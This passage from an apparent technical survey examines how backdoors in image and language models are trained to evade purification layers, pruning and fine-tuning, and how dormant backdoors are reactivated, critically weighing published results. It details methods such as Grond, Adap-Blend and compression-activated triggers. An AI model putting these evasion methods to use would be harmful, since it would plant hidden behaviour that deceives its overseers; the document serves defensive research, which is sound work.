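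Attackers who can only poison data are the most limited. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) tests an attacker who knows the whole dataset and the network's architecture but does not control the training. The defence separates suspicious samples from clean ones by how quickly the model learns them, so the attacker optimised a trigger to make the two look alike. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without the defence and 1.4% with it, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.6%. The defence's designers built this attack, and they optimised the trigger on an ordinary clean model rather than on a copy of the defence.

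## Backdoors trained to survive a known defence

A feature purifier such as the neural polarizer depends on several assumptions about the backdoor. The trigger's signals must differ enough from ordinary ones for a filter to separate them, and the defender's gradient search must find something resembling the trigger. The backdoor must also be active in the version of the network used to train the layer. It also helps if the backdoor runs through only a few channels. Researchers have published attacks on all of these assumptions, and each attack partly solves the attacker's optimisation problem from the previous section. Most of these attacks targeted detectors, pruning or fine-tuning, so their success is only indirect evidence of how a purification layer would perform.

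### When trigger signals overlap with normal ones

Suppose the target label is "plane", and the network represents wings as a direction v in the space of channel values and the trigger as a direction u. Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is u·v. A filter that removes everything along u leaves this much of the wing feature:

$$\|v - (u \cdot v)\,u\| = \sqrt{1 - (u \cdot v)^2}$$

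At a cosine of 0.3, the wing signal keeps about 95% of its length and the model is barely affected. At 0.9, it keeps only √0.19, or about 44%. The later layers are frozen and still detect wings along the original direction v, where only 19% of the old signal remains, so the model would miss many real planes.

The polarizer's weight matrix can do better than this simple removal. It can send u to zero and stretch the part of v perpendicular to u to v's full length. At a cosine of 0.9, the stretch is a factor of 2.3, and it magnifies any random variation along that direction by the same factor. At 0.99, the factor is 7.1. If the two directions coincide, no linear filter can separate them. An attacker therefore wants the cosine as close to 1 as possible.

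Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained networks with a similar aim. They split the network into early layers H, which produce the features, and later layers C, which turn features into a label. A second network, the discriminator D, looks at the features and guesses whether the picture had a trigger. The attacker trains the classifier to minimise

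$$L\left(C(H(x)),\, y\right) - \lambda\, L_D\left(D(H(x)),\, b(x)\right)$$

Here y is the label the attacker wants for x, b(x) is 1 if x has the trigger and 0 otherwise, and L_D measures the discriminator's errors. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce those errors and the classifier to increase them, and λ sets the weight of this second goal in the classifier's training.

The trigger was a white 4 by 4 square on 5% of the training images. One of the defences, spectral signatures, deletes training images with outlying features and retrains the network. Against an ordinary backdoor, it missed at most 2.4% of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate after retraining was 1.5% or less. Against the backdoors trained with a discriminator, it missed 47% to 69% of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate after retraining was 90% to 97%.

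Their pruning test is closer to what a purifier does. The defender had the real trigger and deleted the channels whose average values differed most between clean and triggered pictures. On CIFAR-10, this eventually removed the backdoor, but by then clean accuracy had fallen to 20%. This is the kind of loss to expect from the wing example, though deleting whole channels is cruder than reweighting them. Training the backdoor to resist pruning took 1,000 extra epochs, compared with 30 for the other defences.

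The attack cannot make the features of triggered and clean pictures fully match and still work. If both groups had exactly the same distribution of features, the later layers would give them the same mix of labels, and the trigger could not force a single label. An attacker who expected a polarizer would do better to compare triggered pictures only with real pictures of the target class.

### Hiding by poisoning alone

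Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, attacked the same assumption without controlling the training. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the trigger always appears with the target label, so the network learns one overwhelming signal for it. To prevent this, they also put the trigger on some pictures but kept their correct labels, so the network has to consider the rest of the picture too.

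The correctly labelled pictures weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using a weaker trigger in the training data than at inference time. There are two versions:

- Adap-Blend mixes a picture faintly into the whole image. Each poisoned training image gets a random half of the picture's 16 pieces at 15% strength, and the attacker later uses all of them at 20%. Half of the images with a trigger keep their correct labels.
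- Adap-Patch has four patches. Each poisoned training image gets one of them, partly transparent, and the attacker later uses two at full strength. Two thirds of the images with a trigger keep their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, 150 of the 50,000 training images carried both a trigger and the target label. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four defences that look for separate clusters, detected more than 96% of such images for each of six older attacks, but 6.9% for Adap-Blend and none for Adap-Patch. After the model was retrained on the filtered data, the attack success rate was 69.0% for Adap-Blend and 94.8% for Adap-Patch.

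Stealth made Adap-Blend less effective even without a defence, with a success rate of 76.5% compared with 89.0% for the plain Blended attack. Tripling the number of correctly labelled images lowered the rate to 56.5%. Both attacks also became easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150, because the network still learned a strong trigger signal.

The polarizer reduced Adap-Blend's success rate to a few per cent or less, probably because the attack is designed to hide poisoned images in a training set, where the trigger is weak. The polarizer works at inference time instead, when the trigger is at full strength, and Qi and colleagues say that these images contain stronger backdoor features. Even among the training images, they could still find a difference between the poisoned and clean groups by fitting a linear boundary with knowledge of which images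 were poisoned. NAD, which edits the weights by fine-tuning the model to imitate a partly cleaned copy, also did fairly well. It left Adap-Blend at 9.5% and Adap-Patch at 19.5%, though clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 81%.

The polarizer's success against Adap-Blend is weak evidence that it would withstand an attack that trains with a discriminator, because that attack changes the features of triggered pictures directly and uses the same trigger throughout.

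### Clipping activations back into range

Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, built a purifier for text classifiers that relies on separability in another way. They noticed that a trigger pushes some neurons well outside the values they take on clean sentences. Their purifier gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit and clips whatever falls outside:

$$\bar{a} = \max\left(\min(a,\, z^{\text{up}}),\, z^{\text{low}}\right)$$

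If a neuron's limits are −1 and 2 and a trigger pushes it to 6, the purifier reduces it to 2. The defender starts with very wide limits and uses gradient descent to narrow them, while keeping the model's outputs on clean sentences close to what they were before. To protect clean accuracy, a detector counts how many neurons are more than three standard deviations from their clean average, and the system clips neuron values only for sentences that look suspicious.

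They tested it on BERT, a widely used language model, with four datasets and four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a biblical writing style. The average attack success rate after purification was 23.90%, compared with 71.23% for the better of two purifiers that delete suspicious words. Robust accuracy averaged 73.71%, compared with 85.10% for models without a backdoor on the same sentences. Purification worked less well in some cases. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, attacks using the biblical style still succeeded 57.68% of the time.

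Yi and colleagues also tested an informed attacker, who adds a penalty during training that pulls the activations of triggered sentences towards those of clean ones. On SST-2, this lowered robust accuracy after purification from 81.14% to 75.00% for rare-word triggers and from 57.24% to 43.64% for sentence-structure triggers. Because SST-2 has only two labels, 43.64% accuracy means that the attack succeeded more than half the time. Yi and colleagues nevertheless call the drops moderate and describe the defence as resistant.

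They found that the penalty had brought triggered sentences much closer to clean ones overall, but a few neurons were still far out of range, and clipping those was enough to limit the damage. A stronger attacker could concentrate the penalty on the neurons that the purifier clips, or train with the clipping in place, but they tested neither. Clipping also makes the gradient zero for any value past its limit, so a gradient attack on the finished system would need BPDA.

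### Triggers that gradient search misses

*Gradient Shaping* hid backdoors from gradient search by adding correctly labelled images with a noisy copy of the trigger to the poisoned data. These images teach the network to respond only to a nearly exact copy of the trigger. One for every ten ordinary poisoned images was enough.

A gradient-based search finds the trigger if it gets close enough for the gradient to lead it there. The region where this works is narrow and steep if the network responds only to near-exact copies of the trigger, and wide if it responds to many variations. A narrow region requires more starting points to land in it and smaller steps to avoid jumping across it. Among ten existing attacks, those with a wider region were generally easier to detect, and width explained about 60% of the variation in the detector's score.

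The score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. For an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, the extra images reduced the AUC of Neural Cleanse, a well-known inversion method, from 79.9% to 54.7%. The AUC of a newer method called Pixel fell less, from 91.8% to 80.2%. Neural Cleanse's AUC was still around 55% with steps a tenth of the usual minimum.

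Some defenders then retrain the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger. When a third inversion method, TABOR, reconstructed the trigger, retraining cut the attack's success rate by 97.5 percentage points for the ordinary patch but by only 1.5 points for the modified one.

The patterns that the failed searches returned often worked on clean models too, so they probably exploited natural weaknesses of image classifiers and had little to do with the backdoor. A defender training a polarizer could run into the same problem without any warning. PGD will nearly always find some perturbation that produces the guessed label, and the training loss will fall as the layer learns to block it, even if the real trigger uses other signals.

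However, the polarizer may not need an accurate reconstruction. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues), which compared 12 backdoor attacks and 15 defences, found that inversion often recovers a pattern that overlaps with the attacker's trigger without matching it. A partial match might be enough for a layer that blocks signals instead of pixels. It is unclear how much of that overlap survives *Gradient Shaping*. On the modified backdoors, the reconstructed patch overlapped the real one by less than 20%.

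The attacker can only make the trigger so narrow. If random noise disables the trigger before it disturbs ordinary classification, the defender can add noise to every picture. Zhu and colleagues found that attackers can usually stay within this limit, because ordinary triggers tolerate far more noise than the features the model needs for its task. Under mild JPEG compression, the modified patch worked 69.4% of the time and the ordinary one 71.4%.

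### Spreading the backdoor through the network

Pruning and many kinds of fine-tuning rely on a backdoor leaving a visible mark in the weights, usually a few channels that react strongly to the trigger. A purification layer does not inspect weights, but purification is easier if the trigger's signals are concentrated in this way.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, compared 12 attacks and found that each failed against at least one defence that edits the weights. They then designed Grond, an attack that assumes the attacker controls the training. The attacker runs PGD on a separate clean model to compute a trigger that pushes any picture towards the target class. This trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. The attacker adds it only to pictures that already belong to the target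 class, so all the labels are correct.

After every epoch, the attacker estimates from the weights how strongly each channel can amplify its input, and resets the weights of any channel that stands out to the average for its layer. The network relearns the backdoor in the next epoch, and over many rounds the backdoor spreads across a large number of channels. In effect, the attacker applies a pruning defence during training so that the final backdoor can survive it.

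With 5% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, Grond had a success rate of 98.04% before any defence. It averaged 91.71% after four pruning defences and 93.44% after five kinds of fine-tuning. The best of the other 12 attacks averaged 84.53% after pruning and 64.19% after fine-tuning, and Adap-Blend averaged 66.10% and 33.34%. On one of the newer architectures, Grond's success rate after a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM was 92.02% with the resets and 2.37% without them.

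Xu and colleagues also gave the defender the real trigger. The defender measured how strongly each of 512 channels near the end of the network reacted to it and deleted the most reactive ones. For ten of the older attacks, deleting the channels above some cut-off removed the backdoor and kept the model accurate. For Grond, deleting the reactive channels made the model less accurate on ordinary pictures, because it needed those channels for them too.

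This result is a reason to worry about the polarizer, which normally sits in the same part of a similar network and also works with 512 channels there. But the polarizer can subtract one channel from another, so a backdoor spread over many channels could still lie along a few directions that the layer can remove.

The polarizer may even be well suited to removing Grond's trigger. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, well within the defender's PGD budget of 3, and the attacker computes the pattern much as the defender computes surrogates. If the defender guesses the target label correctly, the search could find a pattern close to the real trigger. But i-BAU also trains on perturbations found by gradient search, and it left Grond's attack success rate at 93.92%.

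### Backdoors that wake after compression

Companies often compress a network before they use it. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which means rounding it, and pruning for compression deletes weights that contribute little. An attacker can prepare a network whose backdoor is dormant until one of these things happens. For quantisation, the attacker chooses weights so that the rounding errors, each of them tiny, add up to a backdoor. If f is the original network, f_Q the quantised one, y the true label of x, T(x) the same picture with the trigger and t the target label, then

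$$f(x) = f(T(x)) = y, \qquad f_Q(x) = y, \qquad f_Q(T(x)) = t$$

A defender who tests or repairs f has no working backdoor to find. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues measured how well existing defences work when the defender compresses the network after applying them. In one of their networks, the attack success rate rose from 0.40% to 99.99% after half of the weights were pruned.

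Their own defence, from 2026, works without observing the backdoor in action. The defender first trains the model to misclassify clean pictures until its accuracy is close to chance. The label that the ruined model still favours most is probably the target. The defender then trains the original model so that, on clean pictures from other classes, the suspected label's score is at least 3 below the highest score. If rounding and a trigger together raise the suspected label's score by 2 relative to the others, the answer no longer changes. Finally, the defender cuts whichever connections into that label changed most during this training, and fine-tunes the model briefly.

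These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, after defence and, where relevant, compression:

| Defence | Backdoor woken by quantisation | Backdoor woken by pruning | Average of nine ordinary backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73 | 99.99 | 96.80 |
| Fine-pruning | 84.00 | 83.01 | 24.64 |
| i-BAU | 10.24 | 76.17 | 15.94 |
| MNP, which prunes by the size of weights | 0.70 | 4.71 | 3.42 |
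| EFRAP, made for quantisation | 0.60 | 99.38 | 89.41 |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | 0.47 | 1.54 | 0.53 |

Logit-Margin Repulsion did best in all three columns, using clean data equal to 1% of the test set. However, Yang and colleagues did not report results against an attacker who prepares for it. The margin holds only on clean pictures, so such an attacker could try to strengthen the trigger's effect or bias the ruined model toward the wrong label.

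A polarizer trained before compression would be at a disadvantage compared with fine-tuning, because it leaves every weight where the attacker put it. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may accidentally disrupt the rounding errors the attacker arranged. To fix this, the defender could compress the network first and then train the layer on the compressed version. If that version rounds its activations as well as its weights, the defender's PGD search will encounter shattered gradients and need a workaround such as BPDA.

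### Tests on purification layers and combined defences

Of these attacks, only Adap-Blend has published results against the neural polarizer. Yi and colleagues tested their activation penalty against BadActs, which clips values and has no trained filter layer. The papers that introduced Adap-Patch, training with a discriminator, *Gradient Shaping* and Grond did not test them against a purification layer. Yang and colleagues did not test the backdoors that activate after compression against one either.

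Pang and colleagues studied other defences in 2020 and found that most were ineffective against adaptive attacks. Combining defences of different kinds, such as one that inspects the model and one that filters inputs, made them considerably more robust. This may be partly because evading one defence can make an attack easier for another to detect. In the same study, attacks with higher success rates were easier for input filters to catch.

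Grond makes this less reassuring because it evaded several kinds of defence at once. The five model inspectors that Xu and colleagues tried flagged at most a quarter of the Grond models, and both input detectors also missed the attack.

A defender who pairs a polarizer with a second defence should choose one that fails for different reasons. This rules out the class-conditional version's own detector, which relies on the same filter. Adding random noise to the input looks more promising. To hide from the polarizer's gradient search, the attacker wants a trigger that works only when copied almost exactly, which is the easiest kind for noise to disable.

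## Triggers changed after the defence is in place

An attacker who did not prepare for a defence may still get past it later by slightly changing the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested this on models treated with six defences. With full access to the defended models, they raised the average attack success rate from 17% to 94%. They concluded that the defences had left the original backdoors dormant instead of removing them. Zhu and Wu also designed the neural polarizer, but it was not among the six defences.

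All six defences change the model's weights. Earlier sections mentioned four of them (Neural Cleanse, NAD, i-BAU and FT-SAM). The other two are SAU, which retrains the model on adversarial examples that fool both the backdoored and the repaired versions, and FST, which resets the network's final layer before fine-tuning.

### Measuring a dormant backdoor

To measure how much of a backdoor remains, Zhu and colleagues defined a backdoor existence coefficient. They compute it in three steps:

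1. Find the backdoor neurons. In each layer of the backdoored model, they measure how much each neuron's output changes when they add the trigger to a picture, and select the neurons most affected.
2. Compare the models. They run the same triggered pictures through the backdoored model A, the defended model D and a clean model C, and record the outputs of the selected neurons. They then compute a similarity score S for each pair of models using centred kernel alignment, which is high if pictures that produce similar outputs in one model also do so in the other.
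3. Rescale and average. They rescale each layer's score so that the backdoored model gets 1 and the clean model gets 0, then average over the N layers.

In symbols,

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

A model's similarity to itself is 1. If, in some layer, the clean model's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.2 and the defended model's is 0.8, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75.

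The coefficient stayed well above zero even when the original trigger hardly ever worked. It was lowest for i-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, whose training resembles adversarial training, and notably high for FST. For most attacks, backdoors were easier to reactivate in defended models with higher coefficients.

However, a high coefficient does not prove that the backdoor still matters. Centred kernel alignment ignores overall scale, so a defence could shrink all the backdoor neurons' outputs to a hundredth of their size without lowering the similarity in that layer. A real defender also can't compute the coefficient, because it requires the trigger and a clean model for comparison.

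### Searching for a changed trigger

The attacker keeps the original trigger and looks for a small change δ to add to it. The change is universal, meaning that the same δ has to work on every triggered picture. If x_Δ is a picture with the original trigger, T the target label and s_k the probability that the defended model gives to class k, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \sum_{x} \left[-\log s_T(x_\Delta + \delta) - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \neq T} s_k(x_\Delta + \delta)\right)\right]$$

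The first term rewards the target label and the second penalises the most probable other label. This has the same form as one of the losses used to train the neural polarizer, with the target label in place of the true label.

Zhu and colleagues ran the search for three kinds of attacker:

- An attacker with full access to the defended model uses PGD.
- An attacker who can only send queries uses a random search. It changes one square of δ at a time, reads the model's scores for the triggered pictures and keeps the change if the loss falls. The limit was 10,000 queries per picture.
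- An attacker who cannot rely on many queries imitates the defence. They apply several known defences themselves, find one δ that works on all the resulting models and use it on the real one.

The first two attackers had 1,000 triggered pictures and could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 brightness levels. The third had more pictures but a tighter limit, an L2 norm of 1, which is less than five levels per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture. This attacker used copies made with Neural Cleanse, NAD and i-BAU to attack FT-SAM, SAU and FST, and vice versa, so it never imitated the actual defence.

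The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over seven attacks. Without any defence the average was 98.26%.

| Defence | Original trigger | Changed trigger, full access | Changed trigger, queries only | Changed trigger, imitated defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 | 99.16 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 | 99.51 |
| i-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 | 85.18 |
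| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 | unclear |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 | 80.55 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 | 70.33 |

For all seven attacks, the paper's figures for attacking FT-SAM through imitated defences are identical to its full-access figures for i-BAU. This looks like a copying error, so the table omits them.

Neural Cleanse had no effect on four of the seven original triggers, so there was little to reactivate in those cases. The last four rows are more informative because their defences had stopped nearly all the original attacks. Attackers with full access restored most of the backdoors, but the Input-Aware attack reached only 21.78% against i-BAU.

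Searching for a new trigger with query access alone worked less well, and sometimes made a working trigger less effective. After NAD, the LF attack still succeeded 75.47% of the time with its original trigger, but only 17.01% of the time after the search. A sensible attacker would keep the original trigger in that case, so the averages for query access slightly understate the threat.

The method also worked on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A fine-tuning defence called CleanCLIP had reduced the average attack success rate to 26.84%. The changed triggers raised it to 80.46% when the attacker had full access and to 70.19% when the attacker used an imitation of the defence.

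### Comparison with models that never had a backdoor

Some of the attacks in the table may have succeeded as ordinary adversarial examples, without reactivating anything. Zhu and colleagues checked this by running the same searches on clean models. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Network and dataset | Full access: clean model | Full access: defended models | Queries only: clean model | Queries only: defended models |
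|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |
| Average | 61.72 | 79.31 | 41.37 | 53.40 |

In the first row, the setting of the main results, the defended models were only 9 points more vulnerable than a clean one when the attacker had full access, and 3 points more when the attacker could only send queries. For i-BAU, the full-access rate of 84.77% is no higher than the rate on clean models. With queries only, SAU, NAD and FST were slightly harder to attack than a clean model. A rise from 4.35% to 95.97%, as with FT-SAM, is therefore much weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than it seems.

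Zhu and colleagues take the control as evidence that defended models are significantly more fragile. That reading is fair on average, and the evidence is clearest for Tiny ImageNet. That dataset has 200 classes, so an ordinary perturbation has more competing labels to beat, which may be why the search did so poorly on the clean model.

The gap of about 18 points between the averages does not measure the share of attacks that used the backdoor. If the search succeeds on the same picture in both a clean and a defended model, it may have used an ordinary weakness in the clean model and the backdoor in the defended one, and the difference would not show in the success rates. The gap also depends on the limit on δ. With a large enough limit, the search succeeded almost every time against all six defences, which leaves no room for a gap. A comparison at smaller limits would better distinguish attacks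 that use the backdoor from those that use ordinary weaknesses, but the published control uses only one limit.

The attack through imitated defences may be better evidence, because its limit on total change, measured by the L2 norm, was little more than a third of the limit for the other two searches. It still succeeded 80.55% of the time against SAU. However, the control covers only the other two searches, so it is unclear how often a change this small would fool a clean model.

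In the slides for their conference talk, Zhu and colleagues also compare the changed trigger with an ordinary universal adversarial attack, which does not start from the original trigger. They found that the changed trigger activated the network in much the same way as the original, while the ordinary attack activated it quite differently. Starting from the original trigger also made the search easier and faster, and the result tolerated random noise better. These findings support the view that many of the attacks did use the old backdoor, though the slides give them only in words.

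### Random noise as a defence

A defender who expects a query search could add fresh noise to every picture. Zhu and colleagues tested this, and their figures match those for the Blended attack. With noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, FT-SAM's clean accuracy fell from 92.88% to 84.84%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 87.29% to 86.36%. At 0.05, accuracy was down to 70.12% and the attack still worked 74.57% of the time. SAU did better, but noise of 0.04 still lowered its accuracy by about 16 points while reducing attack success by 19 points.

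Zhu and colleagues list noise as a limitation of their attack, but at these prices few defenders would use it.

### Relearning a backdoor from a few images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used a different method to look for dormant backdoors. In their retuning attack, the attacker trains the defended model a little further on data that includes a few poisoned pictures. If the backdoor returns much faster than a clean model could learn it, some of it must have survived the defence. They call a model's resistance to this reactivation its post-purification robustness.

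On CIFAR-10, they retrained each model for five epochs on 1,000 images. Of these, five were poisoned for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC, an attack that leaves the labels correct. They deliberately kept these numbers low so that the test would measure what was left of the original backdoor. With ten BadNets images, for example, even a clean model began to learn the backdoor.

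They also included a best case called exact purification, in which the defender has the real trigger and trains the model to label triggered pictures correctly. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, averaged over the four attacks, for a ResNet-18 with 5% of its training data poisoned.

| Model | Before retuning | After retuning |
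|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| i-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 |

The comparison with a clean model is far more conclusive here than in the search for changed triggers. All five practical defences looked as safe as the clean model before the retuning. Afterwards, the backdoor returned in all five, while the clean model stayed below 3%. The test is limited because it requires write access to the defended model, which few attackers have. Something similar could happen, though, if the owner later fine-tunes the model on data from a poisoned source.

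Min and colleagues therefore turned the retuning attack into one that changes only the input. They trained a small network to perturb each picture by up to 16 brightness levels per value. The aim was to make the defended model respond to the perturbed picture as the retuned model would respond to the unperturbed one.

At first these perturbations also fooled clean models, so they were as hard to interpret as Zhu and colleagues' changed triggers. Min and colleagues then added a penalty for fooling the exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one. After that, the perturbations had little effect on clean models or on pictures without a trigger, but they still raised the attack success rate on the five defended models by an average of 66.13 points. This is the best evidence that an attacker can activate a surviving backdoor by changing only the input.

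The attack is called "query-based", but its training procedure needs the outputs of a retuned model. To get that model, the attacker must have the defended model's weights or imitate them. Perturbations made for one defence succeeded only 32.1% of the time on average against models treated with other defences, which may be closer to what an outsider could achieve.

### Distance from the backdoored model

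To explain why exact purification held up, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the purified model, W₁:

$$W(t) = (1 - t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

Min and colleagues mixed the purified model with the backdoored one in varying proportions. With the practical defences, the attack success rate exceeded 20% by the time the backdoored model made up about half of the mixture. With exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. They infer that the practical defences stop too early, as soon as the original trigger fails, when a little retraining can still restore the backdoor.

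Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, pushes the model further away. At each training step, the defender imagines that the model has slipped some distance ρ back towards W₀, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the actual weights W:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla L\left(W + \rho\, \frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2}\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate, and L is the loss, computed with correct labels, on clean pictures and on pictures with a trigger that BTI-DBF reconstructed. In the setting of the last table, the attack success rate was 2.2% before retuning and 4.6% after, almost as low as with exact purification. Clean accuracy was 92.68%, about two points below that of the backdoored model.

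The remedy did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 73.10% to 68.23% and the success rate after retuning averaged 7.48%. ρ is also hard to choose. For the Blended attack, the success rate after retuning was 33.29% with ρ = 0.1 and 0.30% with ρ = 0.9, but the higher value lowered clean accuracy by two points. Min and colleagues used different values for different attacks on CIFAR-10, although a real defender doesn't know which attack to expect. They suggest raising ρ until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. They tested the remedy against retuning, but not against their own input perturbations.

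### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some designers of newer defences have begun to run reactivation attacks themselves. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) introduces a pruning defence called IMS and tests it, along with FT-SAM and SAU, on traffic signs. The attacker could send unlimited queries and compute a separate perturbation for each picture. SAU resisted best, as it had against Zhu and colleagues' query search. IMS was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM, and in half the cases the attack succeeded against it less than 50% of the time. But the model labelled about as many attacked pictures correctly under all three defences, so SAU mostly replaced the attacker's label with another wrong one.

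Other tests retrain the defended model on poisoned data. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes OrthoPurify, which removes suspicious directions from the weights of a model that takes pictures and text as input. After further training on 50 poisoned samples, attacks again succeeded at high rates against models treated with two pruning defences. The success rate rose substantially more slowly for models treated with OrthoPurify, which the paper presents as a sign that the attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch.

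How much such a curve proves depends on how quickly a clean model would learn the same backdoor. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, measured this for language models with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share online to specialise a model. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix. The defence they studied finds the direction u in which a trigger changes the adapter's output most, and removes that direction from B:

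$$B' = (I - u u^{\top})\,B$$

The defence reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0%. Fu and Gao then trained the defended adapter on five poisoned examples, and the backdoor returned fully within one epoch. Against most of the other defences they tried, the attack success rate reached at least 91.7% in the same time. On a clean model, it was still 0% after the first epoch but reached 100% after the second. Only the first-epoch results can therefore show whether a backdoor survived, because after two epochs even a perfect defence would appear to have failed.

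Their explanation is that the defence leaves A, the part of the adapter that comes before B, unchanged. A still passes on the trigger's signal, so the first gradient steps on poisoned data can put the missing direction back into B. Their own defence removes several directions from both A and B and replaces them with directions from a harmless adapter. With it, the attack's success rate was 0% after the first epoch and 43.33% after the second, and the model resisted the new training better than a clean model did.

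### What to expect from a purification layer

None of these studies tested a purification layer trained into an image classifier, so its response can only be inferred from its design. The neural polarizer leaves the backdoor in the frozen weights, so anyone who removes the layer restores the original backdoored model without needing any poisoned images. An attacker who can only submit images cannot remove the layer, so this danger is more likely to come from an insider, or from a colleague who copies the model and leaves out a layer that seems unnecessary.

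Retuning would probably restore the backdoor quickly too. The layers before the polarizer still carry the trigger's signal, as A does in the adapter, and the layers after it still respond to that signal. Training on poisoned images would only have to move the polarizer, a single linear layer, back towards the identity function it started as.

The backdoor existence coefficient would be of little use for this defence. Every layer before the polarizer produces the same output for a given picture as it did in the backdoored model, so each scores 1 however well the polarizer works. With the polarizer near the end of the network, most layers come before it, so the average would be high even if the polarizer worked perfectly.

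It is harder to predict how the layer would fare against a changed trigger. In its favour, the defender trains it on targeted perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3. A change of 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has a norm of about 2.8, so the training covers perturbations as large as those in Zhu and colleagues' full-access search. Defences that train on adversarial perturbations also did somewhat better in that search, where two of them, i-BAU and SAU, had the lowest attack success rates.

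But those rates were 84.77% and 91.48%, and both defences can adjust every weight in the network, whereas the polarizer adjusts only one linear layer. Since the same search fooled a clean network of this type 85% of the time, there is little reason to expect one added layer to bring the rate far below that. A full-access attack would probably succeed on most pictures, and measuring how often the backdoor was responsible would require a comparison with a clean model.

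Attacking through imitated defences may work especially well against the polarizer because the layer is quick to copy. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the attacker's copies used different defences from the target's, and the changed triggers still worked most of the time. Copies that use the same layer should be closer to the target.

The class-conditional version would be only slightly harder to attack. A slightly changed trigger will usually still produce the target label in the undefended model, so the attacker can run the whole search with that label's filter in place and check at the end that the system still selects that filter.

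## What can be proved about removing backdoors

Unlike a test, a proof about a purification layer can cover attacks that nobody has run or even thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold. Zhu and colleagues proved two theorems about the class-conditional polarizer, and cryptographers have studied which backdoors a defender can detect or remove at all.

### A filter that exists but needs the poison labels

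The first theorem concerns an idealised classifier. It turns each picture x into a list of features φ(x), possibly an infinitely long one, and its score h·φ(x) is linear in those features. The attacker poisons the training data, and training picks the h with the lowest squared error on that data. Let M(x) be 1 if a picture is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. If different pictures always have different features, Zhu and colleagues prove that each class y has a non-trivial linear projection P_y with

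$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(h \cdot P_y\,\phi(X),\; M(X) \;\middle|\; Y = y\right) = 0$$

This means that, after the projection, poisoned and clean pictures in the class get the same score on average. A simple projection of this kind starts from the average features of the poisoned pictures, μ₁, and of the clean ones, μ₀. The difference between them is c = μ₁ − μ₀, and

$$P = I - \frac{c\,c^{\top}}{\|c\|^2}$$

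removes everything along c, so the two averages coincide. Zhu and colleagues' own construction is more general, but it also starts from the covariance between the features and M.

To compute c, the defender has to know which pictures are poisoned. A defender using a polarizer has only clean pictures, so M is 0 for all of them and the covariance is zero under every projection, including one that changes nothing. The defender therefore cannot use the condition to tell a good filter from a useless one. In practice, the defender substitutes PGD perturbations for the poisoned pictures, but the theorem does not connect those perturbations to the real trigger.

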